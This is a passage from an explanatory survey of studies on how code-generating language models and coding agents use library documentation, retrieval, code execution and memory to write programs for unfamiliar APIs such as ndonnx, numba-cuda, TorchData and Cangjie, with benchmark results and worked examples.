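Documentation helped every model with both libraries, but only Qwen on ndonnx got above 50%. On numba-cuda, Llama 3.1 70B improved by just over eight points. Oddly, DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model, did worse on ndonnx than Qwen with the same documentation. Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 800 tokens, which may have cut off some of DeepSeek-V3's programs.

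One of their failed programs shows how a model can have all the necessary information and still go wrong. The task was to multiply every element of an array by a number. The prompt included the entry for `ndonnx.multiply`, with the rule that at least one of its two inputs must be an `ndonnx.Array`, the library's own array type. It also included the entry for `ndonnx.asarray`, which converts lists and NumPy arrays to that type. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote this function:

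```python
def apply_gain(x: Array, gain: float):
    return ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)
```

When the test called the function, `x` was not an `ndonnx.Array` and `gain` was an ordinary number, so `multiply` stopped with an error. The model had labelled `x` as an `Array`, but in Python such a label doesn't convert anything. The second line should have been

```python
    return ndonnx.multiply(ndonnx.asarray(x), gain)
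```

The model had to combine a rule from one entry with a function from another. A usage example for `multiply` would probably have shown both in one line.

In another task, the same model called `ndonnx.where(y == 0)`, although the entry in its prompt lists three required arguments. NumPy's `where` also works with one argument, so the model may have been reproducing usage from the more popular library.

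Across the three smaller models, documentation reduced the share of ndonnx calls that used invented functions from 26.3% to 1.6%. But the programs used only 47% of the required functions on ndonnx and 53% on numba-cuda, even though the prompt stated that the task required all of them. A program can sometimes work without one of these functions, but Zhang and colleagues found that models often left out necessary calls, as in the multiplication task.

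### Why one test gives 71% and another 25%

With documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 71.4% of the tasks in NovelAPIBench but only 25.0% of those for numba-cuda. Part of the difference comes from what was in the prompts. The model solved 46.9% of the NovelAPIBench tasks when given signatures and prose explanations, the closest match to what Zhang and colleagues supplied. It solved 52.6% of the ndonnx tasks, though it could already solve 23.4% of those without help. With similar prompts, only numba-cuda looks much harder.

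Usage examples would probably have helped with numba-cuda. Qwen scored 31.0% there with Zhang and colleagues' four synthetic examples per task and 25.0% with the documentation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.2% with the examples and 13.1% with the documentation. On ndonnx, both models did better with the documentation, perhaps because the four examples didn't always include the functions that the task needed. The study didn't test giving the models both documentation and examples for exactly the right functions.

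The number of unfamiliar functions also matters. A NovelAPIBench task centres on one, while the ndonnx tasks need 4.6 on average and the numba-cuda tasks 6.7. Suppose a model handles each function correctly 86% of the time, which is Qwen's success rate on the easiest NovelAPIBench tasks when given all the material. If its mistakes were independent, it would get every function right about 50% of the time on an average ndonnx task and about 36% of the time on an average numba-cuda task. Real mistakes aren't independent, but this rough calculation shows how a model can have a high success rate on single calls and a low one on whole programs.

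Longer programs are harder even with only one unfamiliar API. In NovelAPIBench, the easy tasks typically have 3 missing lines, the medium ones 7 and the hard ones 15. With all the material in its prompt, Qwen solved 86.0% of the easy tasks, 66.9% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the hard ones.

The two studies also select and grade their tasks differently. NovelAPIBench keeps only tasks that GPT-5-mini can solve with the documentation. For Qwen's version of the benchmark, this removed about 22% of the tasks that had passed the earlier filters, presumably including many of the hardest. Zhang and colleagues required only that a person could solve each task, and their unit tests checked the program's results as well as its calls to the library. With documentation, 35.8% of Qwen's numba-cuda programs ran without an error, but only 25.0% passed the tests.

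*Learning from Execution* repeats the test on the same two libraries with two larger models. Documentation raised Qwen3-32B's score from 24.3% to 51.5% on ndonnx, but only from 52.9% to 53.5% on numba-cuda. GLM-4-Plus, a commercial model, rose from 34.9% to 56.2% on ndonnx and from 52.4% to 56.7% on numba-cuda. The researchers point out that many numba-cuda tasks already contain strong hints about CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors, so larger models can solve some of them from general knowledge. This explains the high scores without documentation, but not why almost half of the tasks remained unsolved even with documentation.

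Adding source code to the documentation doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues did this, Qwen's score on ndonnx hardly changed, but its score on numba-cuda fell from 25.0% to 5.1%. In NovelAPIBench, adding source code to signatures and examples raised the score slightly, from 69.5% to 71.1%. The numba-cuda score may have fallen because of the amount of code, since each prompt contained the code for nearly seven APIs, while a NovelAPIBench prompt contained the code for only one, which was usually short.

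Combining documentation with training worked best. After Qwen had trained on PriCoder's synthetic programs, adding the right documentation to the prompt raised its score from 35.6% to 38.2% on numba-cuda and from 48.0% to 56.4% on ndonnx. Even with both, the model failed most of the numba-cuda tasks, so a lack of information about the library was probably not its only problem.

A stronger model might do much better, but libraries that are new to the strongest models are becoming hard to find. *Option-GRPO* (2026) uses a benchmark of 12 recent software kits. By the paper's criterion, GPT 5.5 was already familiar with 9 of them and Claude Opus 4.8 with 10. Only Surya, a computer vision kit, and Tracecat, a security tool, were unfamiliar to both.

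## Finding the right page of documentation automatically

Outside an experiment, someone who asks for a program may not know which library functions it will need. The usual solution is retrieval, in which a search program picks the passages that look most relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt. Models generally do worse with retrieved documentation than when given the right pages, and sometimes worse than with no documentation.

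### From a task to the top five passages

For NovelAPIBench, Liu and colleagues used a typical set-up. They cut the documentation into passages of up to 512 words, with an overlap of 64 words between neighbours. They then used an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector, to compute a vector for each passage. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each task, the same embedding model turned the description and the surrounding code into one vector. The search program found the five passages whose vectors were closest to it and put them into the prompt, ahead of the task.

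A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q is the vector of the task and d the vector of a passage. The dot product q · d multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0.

The simplest vectors are word counts. Suppose a programmer wants to "repeat the elements of a DataPipe" with TorchData, which has a `cycle` function for this. The table compares the request with three shortened descriptions from TorchData's documentation, ignoring small words such as "the" and the difference between singular and plural. That leaves three words in the request and four in each description, so the similarity is the number of shared words divided by √3 × √4 (about 3.46).

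| API | Description | Shared words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `header` | Yields elements from the source DataPipe | 2 | 0.58 |
| `concat` | Concatenates multiple iterable DataPipes | 1 | 0.29 |
| `cycle` | Cycles the specified input in perpetuity | 0 | 0 |

A search that returns the best two passages would supply `header` and `concat` but not the one function the task needs. Two popular methods, tf-idf and BM25, also match words but give rare ones more weight, which doesn't help if the query and the passage share no words. An embedding model can place "repeat" close to "cycle", but the one in NovelAPIBench reads only the first 512 tokens of a passage. Half of the passages were longer, so their vectors reflected only their openings.

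### Early systems from 2022

Washio and Miyao (2022), in *Code Generation for Unknown Libraries via Reading API Documentations*, trained a small neural network on short Python snippets that use only Python's built-in functions and standard library. They then tested it on snippets that use other libraries, such as NumPy and pandas. A search program compared each request with 8,189 descriptions and passed on the signatures of the best five. For every token of its answer, the network computed

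P(token) = P_generate(token) + P_copy(token),

where the first term covers a fixed vocabulary and the second covers the symbols in the request and the retrieved signatures. The pandas method `get_loc` was not in the vocabulary, so the network could only produce its name by copying it.

Without documentation, the network produced none of the names that were missing from both its vocabulary and the request. It produced 4.8% of them when given retrieved signatures and 21.6% when given the correct signatures. On the test set, its BLEU score was 12.2 without documentation, 13.6 with retrieved signatures and 16.0 with the correct ones, though Washio and Miyao did not run any of the code.

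The search program also did worse on new libraries. A fine-tuned embedding model found 37.1% of the right entries when training and test examples came from the same mixture of libraries, but 4.2% on libraries that were not in its training data. Plain tf-idf found 18.9% on those libraries.

Even when the search found the right method, the network could still copy the wrong one. One request was to rotate the labels on the horizontal axis of a plot, which requires `set_xticklabels`. The search ranked `set_yticklabels` first and the correct method second because their descriptions are almost identical, and the network copied the wrong name.

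DocPrompting, another method from 2022, put the retrieved documentation into a language model's prompt, which became the standard approach. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* applied the same idea to libraries the models had not seen. Its search program used two neural networks, one for tasks and one for API entries. The researchers trained them on 40.3 million examples from public code, each of which paired a description with an API the code calls and several it doesn't.

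The tests covered TorchData, Monkey (pandas with its vocabulary replaced) and BeatNum (NumPy altered in the same way). The prompt contained each API's name, its signature and the first sentence of its description. The tests used both Codex, which has 12 billion weights, and CodeGen, an open model with 350 million weights, which was first trained further on public code with API entries inserted before the code that calls them. The scores are pass@1 in percent.

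| Model and library | No documentation | Two retrieved entries | Exactly the right entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, TorchData | 7.16 | 17.98 | 25.03 |
| Codex, Monkey | 1.47 | 1.92 | 3.58 |
| Codex, BeatNum | 6.95 | 9.54 | 8.59 |
| CodeGen with extra training, TorchData | 7.19 | 10.41 | 20.23 |
| CodeGen with extra training, Monkey | 1.19 | 3.41 | 4.59 |
| CodeGen with extra training, BeatNum | 4.44 | 5.90 | 9.62 |

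Retrieval helped in every row, but the scores were very low, even though the researchers had chosen the best of ten settings for how randomly the model picks its tokens. These models were not very good at using documentation. Codex solved 18.88% of the Monkey problems in their original pandas form, so even the right entries restored only a small part of what it lost when the names changed.

The researchers also had three volunteers who did not know the libraries vote on which of the search's top five suggestions to use for each task. This raised the CodeGen model's score on TorchData from 10.41% with two retrieved entries to 15.57%. One task, much like the toy example above, was to repeat a stream six times, and the search did include `cycle` among its suggestions.

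### Four less common Python libraries

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built Codex, ran a larger test in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*. They chose Polars, Ibis and GeoPandas, which are for data analysis, and Ivy, which offers a common interface to several machine-learning frameworks. Fewer than 100,000 Python files on GitHub import each library, compared with more than five million for pandas, so the models had probably seen them, but not often.

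The researchers made one task for each of 1,017 APIs by removing a call from an example in the documentation. The model received the lines before the call and the call's expected output. In one task, the code defines `x` and `y` as the Ivy arrays `[1, 2, 3]` and `[4, 5, 6]`, and the expected output is the array `[5, 7, 9]`. The missing call is `ivy.add(x, y)`.

The tests covered GPT-4o-mini and three open models from 2024: the 32-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. With five pages retrieved by BM25, the average score rose by 83% to 220% relative to the score without documentation, depending on the library. On Ibis, the models solved 19% of the tasks without documentation, 57% with the retrieved pages and 74% with exactly the right page.

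However, the pages still contained the examples from which the researchers had made the tasks, including the missing calls. The model could often copy the answer, and BM25 could match lines of code in the task with identical lines on the page. When Chen and colleagues removed the examples from all pages, the larger Qwen's scores fell from between 66% and 82% to between 22% and 39%. Much of that drop came from the search. The same model still scored between 56% and 84% when it was given the right page without its example. Removing the descriptions or the parameter lists made little difference.

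The researchers also ran a fairer test on 133 Ivy functions that have more than one example. They supplied the right page, but with an example whose output differed from the one the task required. They also added a fifth model, a version of Qwen trained to reason before answering. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | No documentation | Page with a different example | Page without an example | Example only |
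|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 69.2 | 79.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 62.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 57.9 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 74.4 |

Four of the five models did better without the example, because they tended to copy details that didn't fit. One task needed `conv1d_transpose` with the setting `'SAME'`, but the only example on the page used `'VALID'`, and so did the larger Qwen's answer. After the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting, the larger Qwen wrote the call correctly.

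In NovelAPIBench, by contrast, examples were the most useful part of the documentation, even when they had not been used to create the tasks. Ivy may be a special case because its functions resemble those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, so a model can guess much of their usage from the description and an example adds less. NovelAPIBench also supplied up to three examples per API, which makes it easier to see what can vary.

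The search did much worse when the request was in plain language. When GPT-4o described the Polars tasks in words, BM25 found the right page among its top five results only 31% of the time. It had done so 72% to 94% of the time across the four libraries when the request included lines of code that also appeared on the page. The models' average score still doubled, from 21.4% to 42.7%, although the pages again contained the original examples. This test is closer than the main one to what happens when a programmer types a request in English.

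Chen and colleagues also put mistakes into the documentation. Adding `func_` to the front of every API name in the examples lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen by 37%, and those of the larger Qwen by 5%. The same mistake in the descriptions and parameter lists lowered scores by 3% to 8%. An invented extra parameter lowered them by 2% to 6%, since the examples showed that the call worked without it. When an example and the text disagreed slightly, the models usually followed the example.

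### Supplied and retrieved documentation compared

Liu and colleagues ran the same tasks with supplied and with retrieved material to measure how many fewer a model solves when it relies on search. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 71.4% of the NovelAPIBench tasks when it was given all the material on the right API, and 51.0% when the search program had to find that material. The searches were fairly easy because each covered only the libraries from a single field, with between 130 and 668 APIs.

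The right API was sometimes missing from the results, but this explains only part of the loss. For 960 of the 1,670 tasks, the search found the right API with each of four kinds of material. On these tasks, the model still scored 6.4 percentage points lower with retrieval when it had all the material. The search may have returned only part of the entry, or the other passages may have distracted the model. Chen and colleagues saw the second problem in a Polars task that needed `starts_with`. The search also returned `ends_with`, and the larger Qwen model chose it instead. The model solved the task when it had only the right page.

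The 6.4 points amount to about 61 of the roughly 340 tasks that the model lost in NovelAPIBench. The other lost tasks were among the 710 where the search had missed the right API at least once. Better search could therefore recover much of the loss, but probably not all of it.

Zhang and colleagues tested a harder search, in which each task needs several functions. They tried three methods, all with the same embedding model. The simplest retrieved ten API entries for the whole task. EpiGen had the language model split the task into subtasks and retrieved four entries for each. CAPIR also split the task, then had the language model reorder the results to put the most useful first.

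The three methods found between 19% and 23% of the required APIs on ndonnx and between 4% and 10% on numba-cuda. Ten random entries would include about 6% on ndonnx and 1.4% on numba-cuda, so all three methods beat chance but still missed most of the required APIs. The table shows the resulting pass@1 scores, in percent.

| Model and library | None | Simple search | EpiGen | CAPIR | Right entries supplied |
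|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ndonnx | 23.37 | 28.40 | 28.82 | 29.41 | 52.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, numba-cuda | 16.04 | 16.68 | 16.47 | 14.81 | 24.97 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, ndonnx | 20.36 | 14.97 | 16.86 | 18.76 | 38.05 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, numba-cuda | 10.59 | 8.07 | 11.18 | 10.32 | 17.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ndonnx | 15.86 | 15.74 | 11.72 | 13.20 | 30.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, numba-cuda | 8.13 | 6.79 | 9.57 | 8.40 | 13.10 |

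Only Qwen on ndonnx gained much from retrieval, and DeepSeek-Coder and Llama did worse on ndonnx with all three methods than without documentation. The search is difficult because a task describes what the program should achieve, while many of the functions the program needs only prepare the data. For example, the array-multiplication task also required `ndonnx.asarray`, but the request didn't mention converting the input, so a search for similar wording was unlikely to find that function.

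Searching PriCoder's synthetic examples for similar tasks worked better than searching for API entries, for both Qwen and Llama and on both libraries. Searching the examples means comparing one task description with another, so the wording is more likely to match. An example can also include a function like `asarray` that neither description mentions.

The models in this comparison are small and date from 2023 and 2024. In Ou and colleagues' test, retrieved source code more than doubled the score of the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model still failed most of the tasks.

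### When documentation gets in the way

A coding tool that always searches will also retrieve documentation for tasks that don't need it, which can lower its score. In the 2022 experiments, the original CodeGen solved 14.24% of a set of pandas problems on its own but only 9.54% with two retrieved entries. In Chen and colleagues' test, retrieval raised the average pandas score from 56% to 80%, but there the right page contained the missing call.

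Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme case by searching the documentation of ndonnx or numba-cuda for every HumanEval problem, although none of the problems needs either library. With the simple search, numba-cuda's documentation lowered Qwen's score from 85.43% to 58.96%, and ndonnx's lowered it to 69.21%. In one problem, the program had to check whether a dictionary's keys were all lower case or all upper case. The search returned a numba-cuda function that copies data to a graphics processor. Llama 3.1 8B then tried to do the check on the graphics processor, and its program failed every test.

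Retrieval can also interfere with what a model has learned about the library. After training on PriCoder's examples for ndonnx, Llama solved 32.31% of the tasks from memory but only 22.78% with the simple search. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the retrieved entries were often irrelevant and because the training prompts contained no documentation, so the model had not been trained to use or ignore it.

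*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) tested a way to retrieve documentation only when necessary. Its benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 tasks that each need one call to a cloud service from Amazon or Microsoft. To estimate roughly how familiar each API is to a model, the researchers counted how often it occurs in a large collection of public code. A call counts as valid if it names the right function and its arguments fit the signature. The test doesn't run the program, so a valid call can still contain wrong values.

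The model first drafts a call without documentation, and the search program uses this draft as its query. If the model invents a function name, it may still resemble the real one, so searching with the draft partly avoids the problem of different wording. Most of the experiments used a simulated search that returned one entry and was set to pick the right one half the time. This showed the effect of a poor search, but the scores don't show how well a real search would do.

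They retrieve documentation only if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. The function name in the draft is not in the index of known APIs.
2. The model's confidence in the name is below 0.8. The confidence is the lowest probability that the model gave to any token of the name.

Suppose a model drafts a call to `delete_blobs` and gives `delete` a probability of 0.97 and `_blobs` a probability of 0.62. The function exists, but the system still searches the documentation because 0.62 is below the threshold of 0.8. If both probabilities were above 0.8, the model would keep its draft.

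The table shows GPT-4o's results in percent. The last column gives the share of tasks for which the rule led to a search.

| Occurrences in public code | No documentation | Always retrieve | Retrieve by the rule | Searches under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 93.66 | 54.63 | 94.15 | 3.41 |
| 11 to 100 | 78.67 | 53.33 | 82.00 | 9.33 |
| 0 to 10 | 38.58 | 47.94 | 55.43 | 50.56 |

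Always retrieving raised GPT-4o's scores on rare APIs but greatly lowered them on common ones. All three scores in that column are close to 50%, which is how often the search returned the right entry. GPT-4o apparently followed whatever documentation it received, even when it could write the correct call without it. The rule avoided this and also scored higher than always retrieving on rare APIs, because GPT-4o kept more of the drafts that were already right.

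Some models need a more accurate search than others before it is safe to use retrieval every time. For StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, retrieval hurt performance on common APIs unless the search found the right entry more than 80% of the time. In the tests on Polars, ndonnx and numba-cuda, searches based on plain-language requests found it far less often.

The first condition is not enough, because a model can call a function that exists but does something else. With only the check against the index, StarCoder2-3B made valid calls to 36.0% of the rare APIs, compared with 46.1% when it always received documentation. The second condition also misses some mistakes, because a model can be confident and wrong. Even with the rule, DeepSeek-Coder-33B lost 3.4 points on common APIs. Drafting a call, searching the documentation and rewriting the call also takes time, and Jain and colleagues note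 that this may rule the method out where programmers expect an immediate suggestion.

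## Reading documentation and running code in a loop

With ordinary retrieval, a model receives all its documentation before it writes any code, so the search can use only the wording of the task. A coding agent can write a call, run it, and use the error message to decide what to look up next. Running code also reveals facts that documentation often leaves out, such as what kind of object a function returns.

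### One loop on an invented library

Suppose a library called `gauge` reads files from weather stations. The task is to average all the temperatures above 20 °C in the file `may.txt`. The model has found one relevant entry in the documentation, for `gauge.load(path)`, which returns the readings in a file. It starts with

```python
readings = gauge.load("may.txt")
warm = [r for r in readings if r > 20]
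```

Python stops at the second line because it can't compare a `Reading` with a whole number. Neither the task nor the entry for `load` mentioned the `Reading` type, so a search based on the task would probably have missed that type's page. The error message contains the name, so the model can now look it up.

| Step | What happens | Where the new information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model finds `gauge.load` | Documentation |
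| 2 | `r > 20` fails because each `r` is a `Reading` | Execution |
| 3 | The entry for `Reading` lists a number, `value`, and a method, `to(unit)`, that returns the number in another unit | Documentation |
| 4 | The model averages every `value` above 20 and gets 70.4 | Execution |
| 5 | The model prints one element and gets `Reading(71.6, 'F')` | Execution |
| 6 | The model converts the readings with `to("C")` and gets 23.0 | Both |

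The finished program is

```python
readings = gauge.load("may.txt")
temps = [r.to("C") for r in readings]
warm = [t for t in temps if t > 20]
print(sum(warm) / len(warm))     # 23.0
```

The mistake in step 4 is the easiest to miss because the program runs without an error. It is caught only if the model notices that an average of 70.4 °C is impossible or a test fails. An agent that only reacts to errors would have stopped there and returned the wrong answer. It therefore matters whether the agents in an experiment see test results in addition to errors and output.

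### Trying out calls before writing the program

*ExploraCoder* turned this kind of experimenting into a fixed procedure in 2024. The model first reads a summary of the library and four sample plans taken from code examples in the documentation. It then divides the task into steps that should each need only one or two functions. For each step, a search program picks 20 API entries and the model discards the irrelevant ones.

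The model next writes five short programs that try to carry out the step and print what the calls return. The system runs all five and keeps one that worked, preferably one that printed something. It adds that program and its output to the prompt for the next step. When the model writes the final program, its prompt contains this record of calls and the relevant documentation.

The hardest test was the set of 100 TorchData problems that need 8 to 14 functions each. The scores are pass@1 in percent. The researchers believe only the later version of GPT-4 was trained on TorchData.

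| Model | No documentation | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval and trial calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 7.00 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0 | 1.12 | 16.49 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.16 | 3.19 | 14.62 |

An extended version also asked the model to repair its code whenever all five attempts at a step had failed, which raised GPT-3.5's score to 11.5%. With all the documentation the procedure had retrieved but no trial calls, GPT-3.5 scored only 1.22%, so the gain came mostly from running code. When the system chose among the five attempts without checking which had worked, the score was 4.12%.

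Finding errors early also helped. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write the whole program first and then repair it, with the same limit on repairs. That method solved 7.47% of problems on the first attempt and 8.89% with 20 attempts, while the step-by-step version solved 11.5% and 23.51%. If the second of ten calls returns something unexpected, a model that has already written the remaining eight may have to change all of them.

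All these scores are low, partly because the models are from 2023 and early 2024. The researchers also removed the usage examples and detailed explanations of parameters from TorchData's documentation to imitate the sparse documentation of a new or private library.

### A new language, its manual and its compiler

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave stronger models more freedom to decide when to read and when to run code. It used Cangjie, a programming language that Huawei released in June 2024. Learning a new language is harder than learning a library in a familiar one because the syntax is also new. But Cangjie has its own built-in library, and the agents had to find the right functions in its official documentation.

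An agent could search the documentation by meaning, browse its table of contents, open a section, or look up a type by name. It could also run any piece of code and test a complete solution against the public tests. It had 15 turns per task and stopped early if it passed the public tests. Separate private tests determined the score.

The tests were 155 programming tasks adapted from HumanEval and 165 Java functions to translate into Cangjie. In the table, "one search" means one round of up to five queries, and "repeated search" means up to five of these rounds. The model could not run code in either setting. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved.

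| Model and task | No help | One search | Repeated search | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, programming | 45.16 | 59.35 | 65.81 | 81.94 |
| Qwen3-Max, programming | 7.74 | 46.45 | 52.90 | 73.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, programming | 3.23 | 40.00 | 47.10 | 63.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, translation | 33.94 | 36.36 | 57.58 | 76.36 |
| Qwen3-Max, translation | 0.00 | 23.03 | 40.61 | 72.12 |
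| DeepSeek-V3.2, translation | 0.00 | 29.09 | 41.21 | 64.24 |

Claude's 45% without help suggests that it had seen a fair amount of Cangjie in training. The other two models are therefore a better test of learning from documentation, and they improved the most. Strong models solve nearly all of HumanEval in Python, so most of the remaining failures probably came from trouble with Cangjie rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

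Shen and colleagues then removed one tool at a time from Qwen3-Max on the programming tasks.

| Tools | Solved (%) | Compiles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.55 | 80.65 |
| No browsing of the contents | 65.81 | 70.97 |
| No type lookup | 57.42 | 61.29 |
| No search by meaning | 53.55 | 60.00 |
| No running or submitting of code | 53.55 | 59.35 |

Without the ability to run code, the agent scored 52.90%, hardly better than repeated search, even though it had more ways to read the documentation. Removing the search tool instead lowered its score just as much, so running code didn't make up for poor access to the documentation. Without search, the agent often used up its turns before it found what it needed.

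Removing the ability to run code also took away the public tests, so the drop could have come from losing either the compiler's errors or the test results. About 90% of the programs that compiled were correct when the model couldn't run code, and 91% when it could. This suggests that the compiler's errors mattered more, and that the loop helped mainly by getting more programs to compile. The tests might matter more on harder tasks, where a program can easily compile and still be wrong.

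One of Qwen3-Max's successful runs took 12 turns. The task required splitting a string and converting parts of it to integers, so the model began by searching for how to do both. It then tried to open a page that didn't exist, went to the table of contents instead, and found the conversion function there. It tested the conversion separately before writing the whole program. That program failed because it mishandled Cangjie's `Option` type, which represents a value that may be missing. After two more lookups, the next version failed with an "undeclared identifier" error because it didn't import the function. The model searched for the import path and passed the public tests on the following turn.

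On 32 tasks that asked them to repair a faulty program, the agents instead often ran the program first and read the documentation afterwards. The models could solve 56% to 66% of these tasks without help, because the prompt contained a nearly correct Cangjie program. With the loop, they solved 72% to 91%.

### Comparison with models trained on Cangjie

Shen and colleagues also compared the agents with small models trained on Cangjie. One was DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, trained on Cangjie code from official and other repositories and then on 1,200 hand-picked contest problems. It solved 34.84% of the programming tasks, about half as many as the weakest agent. Another was a 7-billion-weight Qwen2 model trained for translation from Java. It solved 61.21% of the translation tasks, while the agents solved 64% to 76%.

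The translation model's programs compiled 85.45% of the time, more often than those of any agent. Like the small model trained on FORM, the translation model had learned to write valid code, but more of its valid programs were wrong.

The study concludes that learning during the task works better than fine-tuning for a language with as little public code as Cangjie, but the agents used far larger models than the fine-tuned ones. A fair test would use the same model for both methods, or let the fine-tuned models run their code too. The fine-tuned models also needed existing Cangjie programs, which the agents did not need.

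### Coding agents on KOCO-Bench

Cangjie's tasks are short and self-contained. In KOCO-Bench, models write functions from real projects built on recent frameworks, which is closer to professional work. Jiang and colleagues used it to test two open-source coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, and Anthropic's Claude Code, allowing each up to 30 steps per function. Claude Code works only with Claude models, so they also ran the open-source agents with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

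| Model and agent | Functions solved (%) | Tokens per function |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B alone | 5.2 | 1,247 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, SWE-agent | 4.5 | 26,583 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, OpenHands | 3.6 | 26,005 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 6.1 | 1,760 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent | 18.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenHands | 17.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 34.2 | 619,923 |

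Claude and Qwen2.5-Coder did almost equally badly without an agent, but only Claude improved with one. A loop gives a model more information, but also a longer record to keep track of. Qwen2.5-Coder has no special training for working as an agent, and Jiang and colleagues found that the open agents built on it often repeated the same tool calls without making progress and gradually lost track of the function they were supposed to write.

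With the same model, Claude Code solved almost twice as many functions as the open agents, perhaps partly because of how much work it did. It used about 620,000 tokens per function attempted, roughly 350 times as many as the model alone. That is about 1.8 million tokens per function solved. The count includes input, and much of the total is probably repeated text, since an agent usually resends the earlier conversation to the model at every step.

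The average also hides large differences between fields.

| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 13.6 |
| Software agents | 5.8 | 38.5 |
| Retrieval systems | 0.0 | 62.5 |
| Model optimisation | 11.1 | 22.2 |

Jiang and colleagues tested ten models without an agent, and none solved any function for retrieval systems, because these functions need framework calls that no model got right from memory. Claude Code's success in this field is the clearest sign that it learned something from the material. But the agents' scores in the field are all multiples of 12.5%, so the field probably had only about eight functions. Each field counts equally towards the average, and without this one Claude Code's average would be about 25%.

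On the reinforcement learning tasks, Claude Code solved more functions than the model alone, but the average share of tests passed fell slightly, from 28.6% to 26.4%. Being able to read documentation and run code wasn't enough for most of these tasks.

The agents could read the project's other files as well as the framework's documentation, source code and examples. The model on its own got only a description and a signature. KOCO-Bench therefore measures only the combined effect of the project's code, the framework's material and the ability to run programs, whereas the Cangjie study partly separated them.

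### Keeping the lessons from earlier runs

An agent normally starts every task from scratch, so it may have to rediscover the same undocumented rule each time. MemCoder, the system in *Learning from Execution*, stores what it learns from running programs and adds it to the prompts for later tasks. It doesn't retry a failed task.

MemCoder has three kinds of memory. For each function, it keeps the latest working program that used it and a short guideline based on past mistakes. It also records function names that the model invented. For pairs of functions, it keeps code that correctly passes the output of one to the other. For whole tasks, it keeps the working solution or, after a failure, advice on what to avoid.

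To choose among earlier tasks, MemCoder multiplies the similarity between the old and new task descriptions by

(passes + 1) / (passes + failures + 2),

which counts how often programs succeeded when the memory was in the prompt. A new memory starts at 1/2. After three passes and one failure, it has a factor of 4/6, or about 0.67.

One of MemCoder's stored guidelines prevents the kind of mistake that DeepSeek-Coder made with `ndonnx.multiply`. A model given only the retrieved documentation made the same mistake when it called `ndonnx.greater_equal` on an ordinary value. MemCoder had saved advice from an earlier failure of this kind, which was to convert inputs with `ndonnx.asarray` first. With this advice in its prompt, the model wrote a program that passed.

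The table compares retrieval alone with retrieval plus memory, using the simplest of the study's three search methods. The scores are pass@1 in percent.

| Model | ndonnx, search | ndonnx, with memory | numba-cuda, search | numba-cuda, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 25.21 | 41.78 | 23.16 | 32.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.48 | 34.50 | 6.31 | 45.99 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25.50 | 44.79 | 11.02 | 27.86 |
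| Qwen3-32B | 31.36 | 49.70 | 49.73 | 68.45 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 26.63 | 52.66 | 54.55 | 71.12 |

Across all models, libraries and search methods, a memory of how earlier programs had failed raised scores by an average of 18.41 percentage points. GLM-4-Plus solved 69.23% of the ndonnx tasks with this memory and its best search method, compared with 56.21% when its prompt contained exactly the right documentation but no memory.

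However, the memories came from earlier tasks in the same benchmark, and the system learned from the benchmark's own tests whether each program was correct. A company would need tests for its everyday tasks to get the same benefit. Some of the gain may also come from adapting solutions to similar tasks. Without the memory of whole tasks, Llama's score on numba-cuda fell from 45.99% to 15.88%. GLM-4-Plus lost only 2.7 points there. It depended much more on the memory of single functions, and its score fell to 53.48% when that memory was removed.

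Storing past attempts isn't enough by itself. *Learning from Execution* also tested two general-purpose memory systems, ReMem and Dynamic Cheatsheet, with the same search method. With Qwen2.5-Coder on ndonnx, they scored 21.42% and 22.01%, below the 25.21% for search without memory.

### What agents read when they can choose

In the Cangjie study, the agents had nothing to read except the manual. In ordinary projects, agents can also read source code, and they seem to rely on it much more. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analysed 557 real sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The agents searched, read or changed a documentation file 3,033 times, and 40 of those actions (1.3%) involved API references. Among lookups alone, the share was 2.3%.

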